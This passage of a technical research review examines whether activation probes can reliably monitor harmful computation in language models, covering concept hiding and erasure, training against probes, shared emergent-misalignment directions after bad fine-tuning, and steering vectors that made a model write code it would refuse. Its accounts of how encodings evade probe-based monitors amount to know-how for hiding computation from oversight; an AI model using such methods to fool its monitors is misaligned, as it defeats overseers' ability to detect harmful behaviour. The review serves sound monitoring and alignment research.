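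The researchers imposed this arrangement, but it can also develop in training. When A and B occurred independently, 13 of 240 networks encoded them in nearly opposite directions, compared with 116 of 240 when the two never occurred together.

No linear map can delete one of two exactly opposed directions and keep the other, so removing the axis that A and B share to erase B more than doubled the network's error on A, from 0.020 to 0.046. Suppressing B's output without changing the hidden activations left the error on A unchanged. Restoring B's offset, as in the first section, then allowed the output to detect 35.5% of the inputs that contained B, at a threshold with a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

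A larger output alone does not establish recovery. A cruder repair, which took the absolute value of B's score before the ReLU, made the output larger, but the AUC was only 0.159 because the output now responded more to A than to B.

When the hidden representation could also change, a linear probe on it fell to near chance after suppression. A probe built from decision trees, which combine many yes-or-no thresholds on the coordinates, still reached an AUC of 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression. The researchers then added random noise at 10% of the typical size of the original hidden values. This noise lowered the tree probe's AUC to 0.502 after suppression, but only to 0.915 before suppression.

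The trace was fragile because training had shrunk B's contribution to the hidden numbers from a length of 0.2 to 0.0023. The artificial data probably helped the tree probe find such a small trace, because it is cleaner than activations in a language model ever are. Each feature is exactly zero 90% of the time, so all fifteen others are zero in about 21% of inputs. In these inputs, the hidden numbers are exactly zero without B and slightly different from zero with it. A probe that could detect B only in these inputs would have an overall AUC of about 0.68, which is most of the way from chance (0.5) to 0.722.

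The sign product is nonlinear, but noise of standard deviation 0.1 would almost never disrupt it, because a coordinate of size 1 would have to move ten standard deviations to change sign. A model that relied on the remnant of B, however, would have to amplify it almost ninetyfold to restore its original size, and would amplify any noise too. The noise test is therefore evidence against hiding a computation by making it tiny, but not against nonlinear codes in general.

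A further experiment shows that B's contribution shrank because training removed B's signal, which nothing used any more and which only interfered with the other features. Starting from the networks with suppressed outputs, the researchers trained only the other fifteen outputs and applied no loss to B's output. B's contribution still fell to 0.0025. It stayed at exactly 0.2 when they set B to zero in the inputs, and it was 0.176 after they trained B's output alone.

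Samanta and colleagues proved a version of this for the case in which B is independent of the other features and the rest of the network stays fixed. If v is B's contribution to the hidden numbers, the average loss on the other outputs is

L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) vᵀHv

where σ² is the variance of B, n is the number of outputs and H measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. Any part of v to which they respond adds to the loss, so training shrinks it, and any part that they ignore can remain. A hidden code in a language model would face the same pressure from every task that shares its directions. It would last longest in directions that other tasks ignore, or where it contributes enough to some trained behavior to pay for the interference.

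### Training against a probe

In that experiment the signal faded as a side effect. Researchers have also trained networks deliberately to defeat a probe, usually to remove a bias. In the standard method, the probe learns to read a concept from the activations while the network learns its main task and tries to make the probe fail. The network minimizes

main-task loss + λ × probe loss

with a negative λ, so that it gains when the probe does badly.

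*Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes* (Fuchs, Groth and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to a network that predicts from pictures whether block towers will fall. The network had learned the shortcut of checking whether each block would stay on the one below if nothing stood on top of it. This shortcut fails when the weight of higher blocks holds in place a block that would otherwise fall, or tips one that would otherwise stay. Training against a probe for the shortcut raised accuracy on such towers from 66% to 88%.

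By the end of this training the probe performed poorly, but the network still encoded the information. When the researchers froze the network and kept training the probe, the probe recovered to the level it reaches on a network never trained against it. The probe was the same two-layer network throughout, so extra flexibility cannot explain the recovery. Fuchs and colleagues argue that the network had been changing its representation faster than the probe could adapt. These changes seem to have also made the shortcut harder for the network's own output layers to use, which would explain the gain in accuracy. If a model hid a computation it needed in this way, that computation would also become harder for the model itself to use.

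They also found a limit to how much pressure such training can apply. When the penalty was very large, the network pushed the probe's accuracy below 50%, and its reliance on the shortcut rose again. A network has to encode the right answer to make a probe wrong more often than chance, and reversing the probe's output would turn it back into a working detector.

Even if a probe fails at one layer, the concept may also remain at another. In *Deep Concept Removal*, Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023) trained image networks on digits with a striped background whose angle revealed the correct label, then tested them on plain digits. They penalized the networks when a linear probe could detect the stripes. With a probe only at the second-to-last layer, two networks reached 98% accuracy on plain digits, but a third reached 84%. The third network had middle layers much wider than its second-to-last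 layer, and adding a probe at the widest middle layer raised its accuracy to about 98%.

*Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) identified a more basic fault, which is that the probe may target the wrong features. The paper proved that a linear probe can give weight to main-task features even when the concept's features alone would classify every example correctly. This happens because training tends to find the boundary furthest from the nearest examples.

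Four examples are enough to show this. In each, the first coordinate carries the task and the second carries the concept, whose label is the sign of the second coordinate. A probe that uses only the second coordinate and a probe that weights both equally each make no errors. The nearest examples are at a distance of 1 from the first probe's boundary, while every example is at a distance of √2 from the second's, so training produces the second probe. Null-space projection, a common removal method, then deletes that probe's direction from every activation.

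| Activation | Concept label | After the projection |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | + | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | − | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 3) | + | (−2, 2) |
| (1, −3) | − | (2, −2) |

The first two examples have lost their task information, but the concept is still readable in the other two. The method normally repeats these steps until no probe can read the concept. Here, a second round would reduce all four activations to zero.

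The same thing happened with real text. Kumar and colleagues began with classifiers that did not use the concept, so a sound removal method would have left them unchanged. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". Whenever these words were correlated with contradiction in the data, repeated projection reduced the classifier to guessing. Stopping early did not solve the problem, because the first rounds of projection can mix the concept into the features the classifier uses. In a test on synthetic sentences, this made a classifier depend on a concept it had not used before.

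Training against a probe failed differently, leaving classifiers on two collections of tweets about as dependent on the tweet author's gender or race as ordinary training did. Kumar and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, a representation that keeps the concept can give the probe the same accuracy as one that lacks it and also work better for the main task, so the training objective can favor keeping the concept.

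### Erasing a concept from nonlinear probes too

Concept erasure offers firmer results because its linear methods come with proofs. LEACE, for example, edits the activations so that no coordinate has any covariance with the concept's label, which prevents linear probes from recovering the concept. The sign-product code meets that condition without any editing, so the guarantee does not rule out nonlinear encodings. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that nonlinear predictors can still recover a concept after linear erasure, and describes nonlinear erasure as largely an open problem.

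One early approach to that problem added nonlinear functions of the coordinates, such as products, and then applied linear erasure to the enlarged list. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out that this protects only against probes that are linear in those functions. For example, erasing every product of two coordinates would remove a concept stored in the product of two signs but miss one stored in the product of three. In their tests on three datasets, nonlinear probes still scored 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after erasure with the best earlier methods.

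Obliviator minimizes HSIC, a measure of the dependence between the activation and the label. HSIC sums the squared covariances between smooth functions f of the activation and g of the label over a set of independent pairs of functions. With a suitable family of functions, HSIC is zero only if the activation and the label are statistically independent, in which case no probe can beat chance. For the sign product, f = x₁x₂ and g = m have a covariance of 1, so HSIC would detect the code if the family included them. In practice, Obliviator estimates HSIC from a finite sample and reduces it step by step, so it aims for independence but cannot certify it.

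Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, try to erase a concept while preserving everything else. An encoder turns each activation x into an erased version z, and a decoder has to rebuild x from z and the concept's label. A penalty based on HSIC pushes z towards independence from the label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, z only has to contain the other information in x. For the sign product, the ideal encoder would keep z = s, and the decoder would rebuild the activation as (s, s·m).

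They proved that perfect reconstruction and exact independence together remove all information about the concept and keep as much other information as possible. The proof assumes the concept is independent of everything else in the activation, which is rarely true of real concepts. It also doesn't guarantee that training will achieve either condition.

The usual test uses short biographies, and the goal is to erase gender while keeping information about profession, which has 28 classes. On activations from BERT, an older language model, Simai and colleagues reduced the accuracy of gender probes to about 56%, which is close to chance on this data, and kept about 74% accuracy on profession. At a similar level of erasure, Obliviator kept about 61% accuracy on profession with profession labels and 56% without them. The loss of profession accuracy therefore depends heavily on the method, but also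 on the model. Akbari and colleagues found that supervised erasure reduced profession accuracy much less with activations from DeepSeek-LLM-7B than with those from BERT, and attribute the difference to a cleaner separation of gender and profession in the larger model.

If no function can recover a concept from an activation, the model's later layers cannot recover it from that activation either, so full erasure does not help a model that still needs the concept. A hidden computation therefore needs an encoding that the later layers can decode but the monitor's probe cannot. In principle, a different probe could decode any such encoding by copying the steps that the later layers perform.

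But finding that probe may be hard. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has 4,096 weights to learn. A full quadratic probe also has a weight for each of about 8.4 million squares and products, and including products of three different coordinates would add another 11.4 billion. Training has already adapted the model's later layers to the code, while the defender has to find it with limited labelled examples.

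### When the probe does the computing

A more flexible probe detects more codes, but its success is weaker evidence that the model uses what the probe finds. Suppose the model stores two unrelated signs, a and b, in an activation for separate purposes. A product probe can determine perfectly whether a and b agree, even if the model never compares them. The activations look exactly like those of the sign-product code, with a in place of s and b in place of s·m, so no probe can distinguish a disguised concept from two independent facts using the activations alone.

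Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general result of this kind for methods that match networks to algorithms. Like the test that Méloux and colleagues applied to XOR, these methods swap in activations from a different input and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. They normally use a linear map from the algorithm's variables to the activations. Sutter and colleagues showed that if any reversible map is allowed, every network matches every algorithm, under fairly weak assumptions such as that different inputs always produce different activations.

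They confirmed this on the task with Mary and John. With nonlinear maps, the predicted changes occurred in 100% of cases in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They also aligned the algorithm with small trained models that cannot do the task. As training progressed, though, perfect alignment needed less complex maps. The complexity a map needs to succeed is therefore more informative than whether a successful map exists.

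A similar problem arises when a monitor uses a very flexible probe. Activations usually retain much of the input text, so a large enough probe could in effect recover the request and classify it as harmful or harmless itself. Such a probe might be a useful filter for requests, but it would not show whether the model is carrying out a harmful computation, and it would offer little beyond what a separate text classifier could.

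Two checks can help tell these cases apart. One is to train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. If it does as well there, the probe is computing the answer itself. The other is to intervene on the activations while keeping the proposed encoding simple and fixed. If later layers use the product of two signs, flipping both signs should leave the behavior unchanged, and flipping only one should reverse it. If later layers use the signs separately, flipping both should change two behaviors.

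No probe can guarantee detection. Theoretical results show that, in certain kinds of network, someone who controls training can plant a behavior that no efficient test can detect, assuming some cryptographic problems are as hard as they appear. These results concern networks built deliberately to hide something, and do not imply that ordinary training would produce such an encoding.

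## Whether training settles on the same representation of harm

A network could produce the same behavior using many directions, circuits and encodings, but ordinary training may never reach most of them. If separate training runs tend to learn the same representation, a monitor built for one model may work on others, at least while nothing pushes training towards a different one. The most direct evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave on unrelated topics.

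### One direction from different kinds of bad advice

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original case of emergent misalignment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. This misbehavior largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the flawed code alone does not explain it.

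In 2025, Soligo and colleagues compared copies of one Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice, such as bad medical and financial advice. For each copy, they calculated a direction, the average difference between activations for misaligned and aligned answers. According to Nadaf's summary, the cosine between any two of these directions was above 0.8 in all but four layers, compared with about 0.014 for random directions. Removing one copy's direction from its own activations at every layer cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from copies trained on other data with other settings reduced misalignment by 90% in one case and 78% in another.

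The convergence extends to attention heads. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. In each resulting model, they ranked 368 heads by how far each one moved the activations towards that model's misalignment direction. The same three heads were in the top five every time, whereas three random lists of five would almost never share even one. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the original model reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% after medical training, from 50.7% to 12.5% after financial training and from 41.7% to 11.1% after sports training. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Their outputs kept 59% to 119% of their effect on which answers the model preferred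 when moved from one model to another, though this test used only nine prompts.

In each of these studies, every fine-tuned model started from the same weights. The results show that different bad data change the same starting model in similar ways, but they don't show that all models would represent misalignment in the same way.

### Why training would prefer one solution

Suppose training rewards a model for bringing 3x + y to 10, where x and y are its movements along two directions and both start at zero. The pairs (3, 1), (0, 10) and infinitely many others work equally well. But x has three times as much influence as y, so gradient descent moves three units along x for every unit along y and stops at (3, 1). That is also the solution closest to the starting point, at a distance of 3.2, compared with 10 for (0, 10). Every run that starts at zero therefore reaches the same solution.

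A similar preference may explain why narrow training has broad effects. A model could learn to give bad advice only on the training topic, but Soligo and colleagues reported in 2026 that the general solution is easier to reach. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes this comparison as based on measures of efficiency and stability. A solution is more efficient if it achieves the same training loss with a smaller change to the model, and more stable if small disturbances raise that loss less. Training is more likely to find an efficient solution, as in the toy example, and more likely to stay at a stable one, because each batch of examples pushes the weights in a slightly different direction.

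Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules to look for less harmful solutions. Some schedules repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. None of the runs that learned the advice equally well were meaningfully better aligned on other topics. However, changing the schedule does not penalize solutions that generalize harm to other topics, so this search does not rule out a narrow solution that limits the harm to financial advice.

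The general solution may be efficient because the model already contains most of it. Nadaf had an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. For each of four topics, including code, Nadaf kept the four main directions in which the activations differed between the two readings. The subspaces spanned by these directions overlapped by 0.51 on average across topics, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008.

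Removing this structure from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding it to the unmodified model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Nadaf concludes that fine-tuning strengthens an existing representation of what kind of author is writing. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) had proposed a similar account based on personas.

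Separate runs would then converge because they all strengthen something they inherited. But removing the subspace also stopped the model from giving the bad advice in its training data, so the intervention may have removed the ability to portray any bad character. Nadaf did not run the test that could distinguish this from removing misalignment alone.

### Where the directions differ

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter models, Olmo 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and compared the resulting misalignment directions across layers. They found that the agreement between directions depends on the format of the training data.

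| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

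The most informative comparison is between medical advice and the same advice written as code, because only the format differs. As with the refusal directions, a cosine near 0.5 is consistent with a shared part plus a separate part. Here the shared part would be misalignment and the separate part would be format. The high cosines between advice data sets may therefore partly reflect their shared format.

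Format alone cannot explain why the medical-advice and insecure-code directions lack a clearly positive cosine, since a shared misalignment component should still have produced one. Li and colleagues also removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Removing the medical-advice direction lowered the model's misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. A monitor that used the insecure-code direction as a general sign of misalignment could fail on this model.

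This could still be consistent with Nadaf's finding that code shares a subspace with the other topics, because two perpendicular directions can lie in the same four-dimensional subspace. Nadaf also held the text constant and studied a model before fine-tuning, while Li and colleagues compared single directions after fine-tuning. A monitor that reads several dimensions might therefore generalize better than one that reads a single direction, but neither study tested this.

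The training method also affects the direction in which activations shift. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA limits the change to each weight matrix to a chosen number of independent directions, called the rank, while full fine-tuning can change every weight freely. The cosine between the average change in activations and a misalignment direction was 0.17 for LoRA with rank 1, 0.05 with rank 64, and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, and to about 0.3% with full fine-tuning.

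Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a tightly restricted update has to reuse the existing misalignment direction, while a larger one can learn insecure coding separately. The fully fine-tuned model hardly misbehaved outside coding, so the negative cosine is not evidence that misalignment moved to a different direction. Full fine-tuning on secure code also moved the activations in the negative direction by a similar amount. However, full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers, so the outcome depends on both the data and the method.

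Even the misaligned behavior does not appear in every run. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports tests of 12 open models, 11 of them with two random seeds. Two models became misaligned with both seeds, and three gave inconsistent results. The evidence for shared directions therefore comes from the subset of models where the effect is strong enough to study.

Directions from different model families are harder to compare because each family has its own coordinate system, and a cosine between two directions is meaningless until a map relates their systems. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) trained small Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models on the same insecure code. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the number of answers containing unrequested code by 21 to 51 out of 115. Subtracting a direction mapped from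 another family reduced it by 13 to 46 in six of the twelve pairings, but random or perpendicular directions had comparable effects, so there is no evidence that the mapped direction itself mattered.

Syed's test used 115 prompts to fit maps between spaces with more than a thousand dimensions, so the maps may have been too imprecise to carry a shared direction. Unrequested code is also a poor measure of harmful intent. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found more agreement in what the features represent. In four models, bad training data strengthened the same broad kinds of features, including ones for manipulation, sarcasm and requests to bypass restrictions.

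Shared pretraining seems to help a direction transfer between models. Drake and Eberstadt took a direction from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

### Probes carried over to later versions of a model

Developers often release several models trained from the same base, and a fixed probe saves them from collecting labels and training a new probe for each one. Tsatsos's probes kept nearly all their AUC after distillation turned the harm direction by up to 35°. Tsatsos also tested them on OR-Bench, a separate collection of harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, where the AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. The size of the turn did not predict the change in AUC. Distillation also turned 38 directions unrelated to safety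 by comparable amounts, so the turning was not specific to harm.

However, AUC measures only how well a probe ranks examples, and an operator also has to choose a threshold for flagging them. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming requests in the original models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. A probe can therefore still rank examples as well as before while raising more false alarms.

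Changes to the prompt can also make a fixed probe fail. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) examines models after their prompts are adapted for a task. Probes that scored 0.77 to 0.83 out of 1 on the original activations scored 0.16 to 0.73 afterwards. Padding the prompt to the same length lowered scores similarly, so a fixed probe's failure does not by itself show that a model has adopted a new mechanism.

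### When training has a reason to differ

Convergence in ordinary runs shows which solution training reaches when all are allowed, but not how much worse the alternatives are or whether training would find them if the usual solution were penalized.

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) identified 20 features at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that controlled misalignment after training on bad financial advice. They then fine-tuned the model on six other kinds of bad data, with a penalty whenever these features moved in the misaligned direction. Misalignment fell by 93% on average, and the models still learned most of the narrow task. Fine-tuning on different data therefore uses largely the same features when training is short, although they also found that training can bypass these features.

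With longer training, misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty. It returned even when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all the layers after layer 20, so its return did not require changes to those layers. Misalignment disappeared when they replaced the trained model's layer-20 activations with the original model's during answer generation, so the signal arose at or before that layer. A new search also found other layer-20 features that could control the behavior. This is good evidence that training had moved the signal to different directions in the same layer.

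The toy example shows why such a move can take time. A penalty on x makes (0, 10) the only solution with no error and no penalty. If the penalty is strong enough to keep x near zero, training has to rely on y, which reduces the error about ten times more slowly. The real experiment is less simple, because the model learned the narrow task early and only the broad misbehavior returned late.

Some kinds of pressure strengthen the usual representation instead of moving it. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the misalignment direction from a model's activations while fine-tuning it on bad medical advice, and misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%. In the toy example, subtracting 2 from x during training means that 3x + y has to reach 16 to compensate. Gradient descent then stops at (4.8, 1.6), and the total is too high once the subtraction ends.

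Nadaf prevented misalignment by completely removing a subspace, and the misalignment had not returned after a second pass through the training data. There may have been no good alternative to that subspace, or training may have needed more time to find one. The result may also differ from that of the penalty experiment because the two methods blocked different amounts. Nadaf removed a subspace at three layers, while Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalized 20 features at one layer. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu added the newly discovered features to the penalty, misalignment stayed consistently lower during long training. Blocking more of the alternatives therefore helps, but nobody has shown how many a defender would have to block.

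## Why the alternative activations lie far from the original ones

When a search finds another activation that produces the same behavior, the new activation is often far from the original. Much of that distance can come from directions that later layers hardly use, so a large distance is weak evidence that the computation has changed. The distance also depends on the reference point and the metric.

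### Measures of distance

An alternative that fools a probe may be far from ordinary harmful activations but close to harmless ones, or it may be far from both. Three common measures can also disagree about which of several activations is furthest from a reference point. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two activations. Cosine compares their directions and ignores their lengths. Mahalanobis distance scales each direction by how much ordinary activations vary along it. If the coordinates vary independently, it is

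√((Δ₁/σ₁)² + … + (Δ_d/σ_d)²)

where Δᵢ is the displacement in coordinate i and σᵢ is that coordinate's standard deviation.

Suppose ordinary activations cluster around (20, 0), with a standard deviation of 10 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The table compares three other activations with that center.

| Activation | Euclidean distance | Cosine | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
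| (40, 0) | 20.0 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| (20, 5) | 5.0 | 0.97 | 5.0 |
| (2, 2) | 18.1 | 0.71 | 2.7 |

The furthest activation is (40, 0) by Euclidean distance, (2, 2) by cosine distance and (20, 5) by Mahalanobis distance. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses Mahalanobis rather than Euclidean distance because Euclidean distance treats all directions as equally informative. The paper counts an activation as normal if its Mahalanobis distance is below the 95th percentile for ordinary activations.

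None of these measures takes account of what the model does with an activation. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, instead measure a displacement δ by how much it changes the next-token probabilities. For small displacements, the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities is approximately

½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

Here J contains the rates at which the final activation changes with the activation at the chosen layer, and H is the covariance of the token vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) tested a formula of this kind on 11 models with up to 1.5 billion weights and found a median ratio of measured to predicted change of 1.000.

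### The used and ignored parts of a displacement

Any displacement is the sum of a part along directions that the later layers use and a part along directions that they ignore. Preserving the behavior constrains only the used part. Suppose activations have 4,096 numbers, the later layers use 10 directions, and the alternatives vary randomly with standard deviation σ in every direction. A random vector in n dimensions has a length of about σ√n, so the lengths of the two parts are

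used: σ√10 ≈ 3.2σ

ignored: σ√4,086 ≈ 63.9σ

The unused directions account for 99.8% of the squared distance, so an alternative that matched the original exactly in the 10 used directions would still typically be 64σ away.

This calculation assumes that something moves the activation in the ignored directions. Searching for the same behavior does not do this by itself, so gradient descent that started at the original activation would leave it unchanged in those directions. The difference in those directions becomes large if the search starts from a random point, has to avoid earlier solutions, or is also optimized to lower a probe's score. If only the random start is responsible, a small penalty on distance from the original activation would remove this difference without affecting the behavior.

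A single prediction could plausibly use 10 directions. If a model gives nearly all its probability to 11 tokens, their vectors can differ along at most 10 directions, so H has almost no weight outside those directions. Wang and colleagues also note that most of H's weight lies in a low-dimensional subspace, because the model usually gives only a few tokens much probability.

A behavior that involves many predictions uses more directions. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) compressed the final activations of six models into fewer dimensions and measured how well they still predicted text. The models needed 70% to 90% of the dimensions to stay within 5% of their original perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error. If the later layers used 80% of 4,096 dimensions, the ignored part in the example would shrink from 64σ to 29σ. The number of dimensions needed varied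 greatly between tokens. In GPT-2, 34% of predictions survived compression to eight dimensions, while 39% needed more than 128, and rare words generally needed the most.

Quemy also pushed GPT-2's final activations by equal amounts in different directions. Pushes along the eight most influential directions changed the output by an average KL divergence of 6.0, compared with 0.56 for random directions and 0.12 for the eight directions along which ordinary activations vary most. So in GPT-2, an activation can move a long way in Euclidean distance while its Mahalanobis distance and its effect on the output stay small. This may not hold in other models, since variance in the last layers of the Pythia and Qwen models was much less concentrated in a few directions.

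A large movement can affect the later layers even in a direction that has no first-order effect on them. Suppose an activation of length 100 moves by 100 at right angles to itself. Its length rises to 141, so the normalization before the next block shrinks its original contents to 71% of their former size.

### The lengths of the orthogonal code vectors

An experimenter found orthogonal steering vectors that made a small Qwen model write code it would usually refuse to write. The original vector had a length of 7, while the alternatives had lengths of around 20 until about the 700th and then gradually shrank towards zero. When the experimenter scaled some of the working alternatives down to a length of 7, the model refused the request.

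How the original vector was chosen could explain part of this difference. It was chosen in a search for its large effect on layer 16, so most vectors at right angles to it will have less effect per unit of length and need to be longer to have the same effect.

The alternatives may also contain a large ignored part. Suppose an alternative of length 20 consists of a used part of length 7 and a perpendicular ignored part of length 18.7. Scaling the whole vector down to length 7 would shrink the used part to about 2.5, which may be too little to produce code, whereas removing only the ignored part would leave a working vector of length 7. The failure of the rescaled vectors therefore doesn't prove that the alternatives must be long. The search did not penalize length, and according to the original blog post, a penalty might have led to shorter vectors.

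One of the post's two explanations for why so many alternatives exist is redundant storage. A model that packs many features into overlapping directions might store a common feature, such as code, in several places and use whichever copy interferes least with everything else. This predicts more alternatives for common features than for rare ones. But answering like an alien turned out to have about as many working vectors as code, even though it must be much rarer in training data, which is evidence against redundant storage. An earlier comparison seemed to support the prediction, because the output probabilities stayed close to those of the original vector for many more code vectors than alien vectors, but the experimenter later called this comparison misleading.

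The other explanation is that the alternative vectors push activations outside the model's normal range, where they happen to trigger the behavior. The lengths of the vectors fit this explanation. The post argues against it on the grounds that the vectors also work on other prompts, but a large enough push could have the same effect on many prompts whether or not the activations stayed in the normal range. A more direct test would be to have the model write a lot of code without steering and check whether its activations ever go far along the alternative vectors. The post suggests this test but does not report running it.

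Standard steering vectors, which are calculated from average differences between activations, can also push activations outside the normal range. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that they almost always produce activations that no prompt can produce. The result concerns exact matches, so a steered activation could still be very close to a natural one. The evidence favors the out-of-range explanation over redundant storage, but the selection of the original vector and the lack of a length penalty might explain the lengths without either.

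### Flat regions around ordinary activations

An activation can also move some distance along directions that later layers do use before the output changes much. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 while keeping their length constant. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which moves an activation by 68% of its length. Random starting points with the same mean and covariance as real activations had no such flat region around them.

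*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski et al., 2024) found that these regions emerge during training and become more sharply defined in larger models. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) traced them to the MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large. Each successive layer made the regions flatter and their boundaries sharper. Holding the MLP outputs constant made the regions disappear, while holding the attention outputs constant changed them little.

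A threshold of this kind would explain why the rescaled code vectors had no visible effect. A vector scaled from length 20 to 7 would keep 35% of its effect if the effect were proportional to length, but it stays inside the flat region if the threshold for these directions lies between 7 and 20. The original vector can cross the threshold at a length of 7 because the search selected it for its large effect.

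The threshold depends strongly on direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found that the most sensitive directions they tested were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least. They also compared single directions for concepts such as gender and wealth with mixtures of two, and found that the response depended on the sum of the displacement's components, each raised to a power p. Random directions gave p ≈ 2, which means only the overall length matters once each direction is scaled by its sensitivity. For concept directions, the median p was about 2.3, and the result held in six models.

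With n equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to be longer than a displacement along just one of them by a factor of

n^(1/2 − 1/p)

With p = 2.3, a displacement spread over two directions can be about 5% longer before the output changes. If the rule also held for 800 directions, far more than the experiment tested, the displacement could be 1.55 times as long. This alone would not explain why the code alternatives were almost three times as long as the original.

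Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that ordinary activations in models with seven to eight billion weights lie in many separate regions of this kind, which they call basins. Steering can move an activation from one basin to another. When they moved the activation at the first token of a reply into the basin for refusals, Llama 3 refused to explain why the sky is blue. They also adjusted the strength of a steering vector at each token so that the activation landed in the basin for Chinese. On text from a different source than the tuning data, this produced 77.9% Chinese tokens, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. The gain is modest, but it suggests that the basins affect the output.

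Flat regions do not extend indefinitely. Bailey and colleagues searched for activations that were almost orthogonal to natural ones but preserved the model's behavior, and found none. In the example with 10 used directions, such activations should be common, because two activations that share the used part and differ randomly in the rest would have a cosine of about 10/4,096, or 0.002. The failed search does not prove that none exist, but it suggests that real models use many more directions than the example assumes, or tolerate less movement in the others. The basins are consistent with this, since Finlayson and colleagues found that the later layers amplify small differences most at around 90° from an ordinary activation.

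### Distance and mechanism

Because the ignored part can be large, two distant activations may drive exactly the same computation in the later layers. A nearby activation can also produce the same answer through a different computation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, constructed a small example with three units:

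u₁ = ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The network answers A if any unit is active and B otherwise. Ordinary inputs of class A produce the activation (1, 0, 1, 0), which turns on u₁, or (0, 1, 1, 0), which turns on u₂. Ordinary inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), and neither turns on any unit. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now answers A, but only because this activation turns on u₃, which no ordinary input does. The new activation is still closer to each ordinary class A activation (a distance of 0.87) than those two are to each other (1.41).

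Similar behavior from very different steering vectors is also weak evidence of separate mechanisms. Venkatesh and Kurapath calculated vectors for the same traits by two methods. The cosines between the two methods' vectors were between −0.54 and 0.32, but the resulting trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. To first order, vectors that point in partly opposite directions would tend to have opposite effects, so the scores may again be similar because the steering was weak.

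Researchers could get better evidence from the later layers by checking which units respond to each activation, or by removing the part of the displacement that seems not to affect those layers and seeing whether the behavior persists.

### What an anomaly detector leaves open

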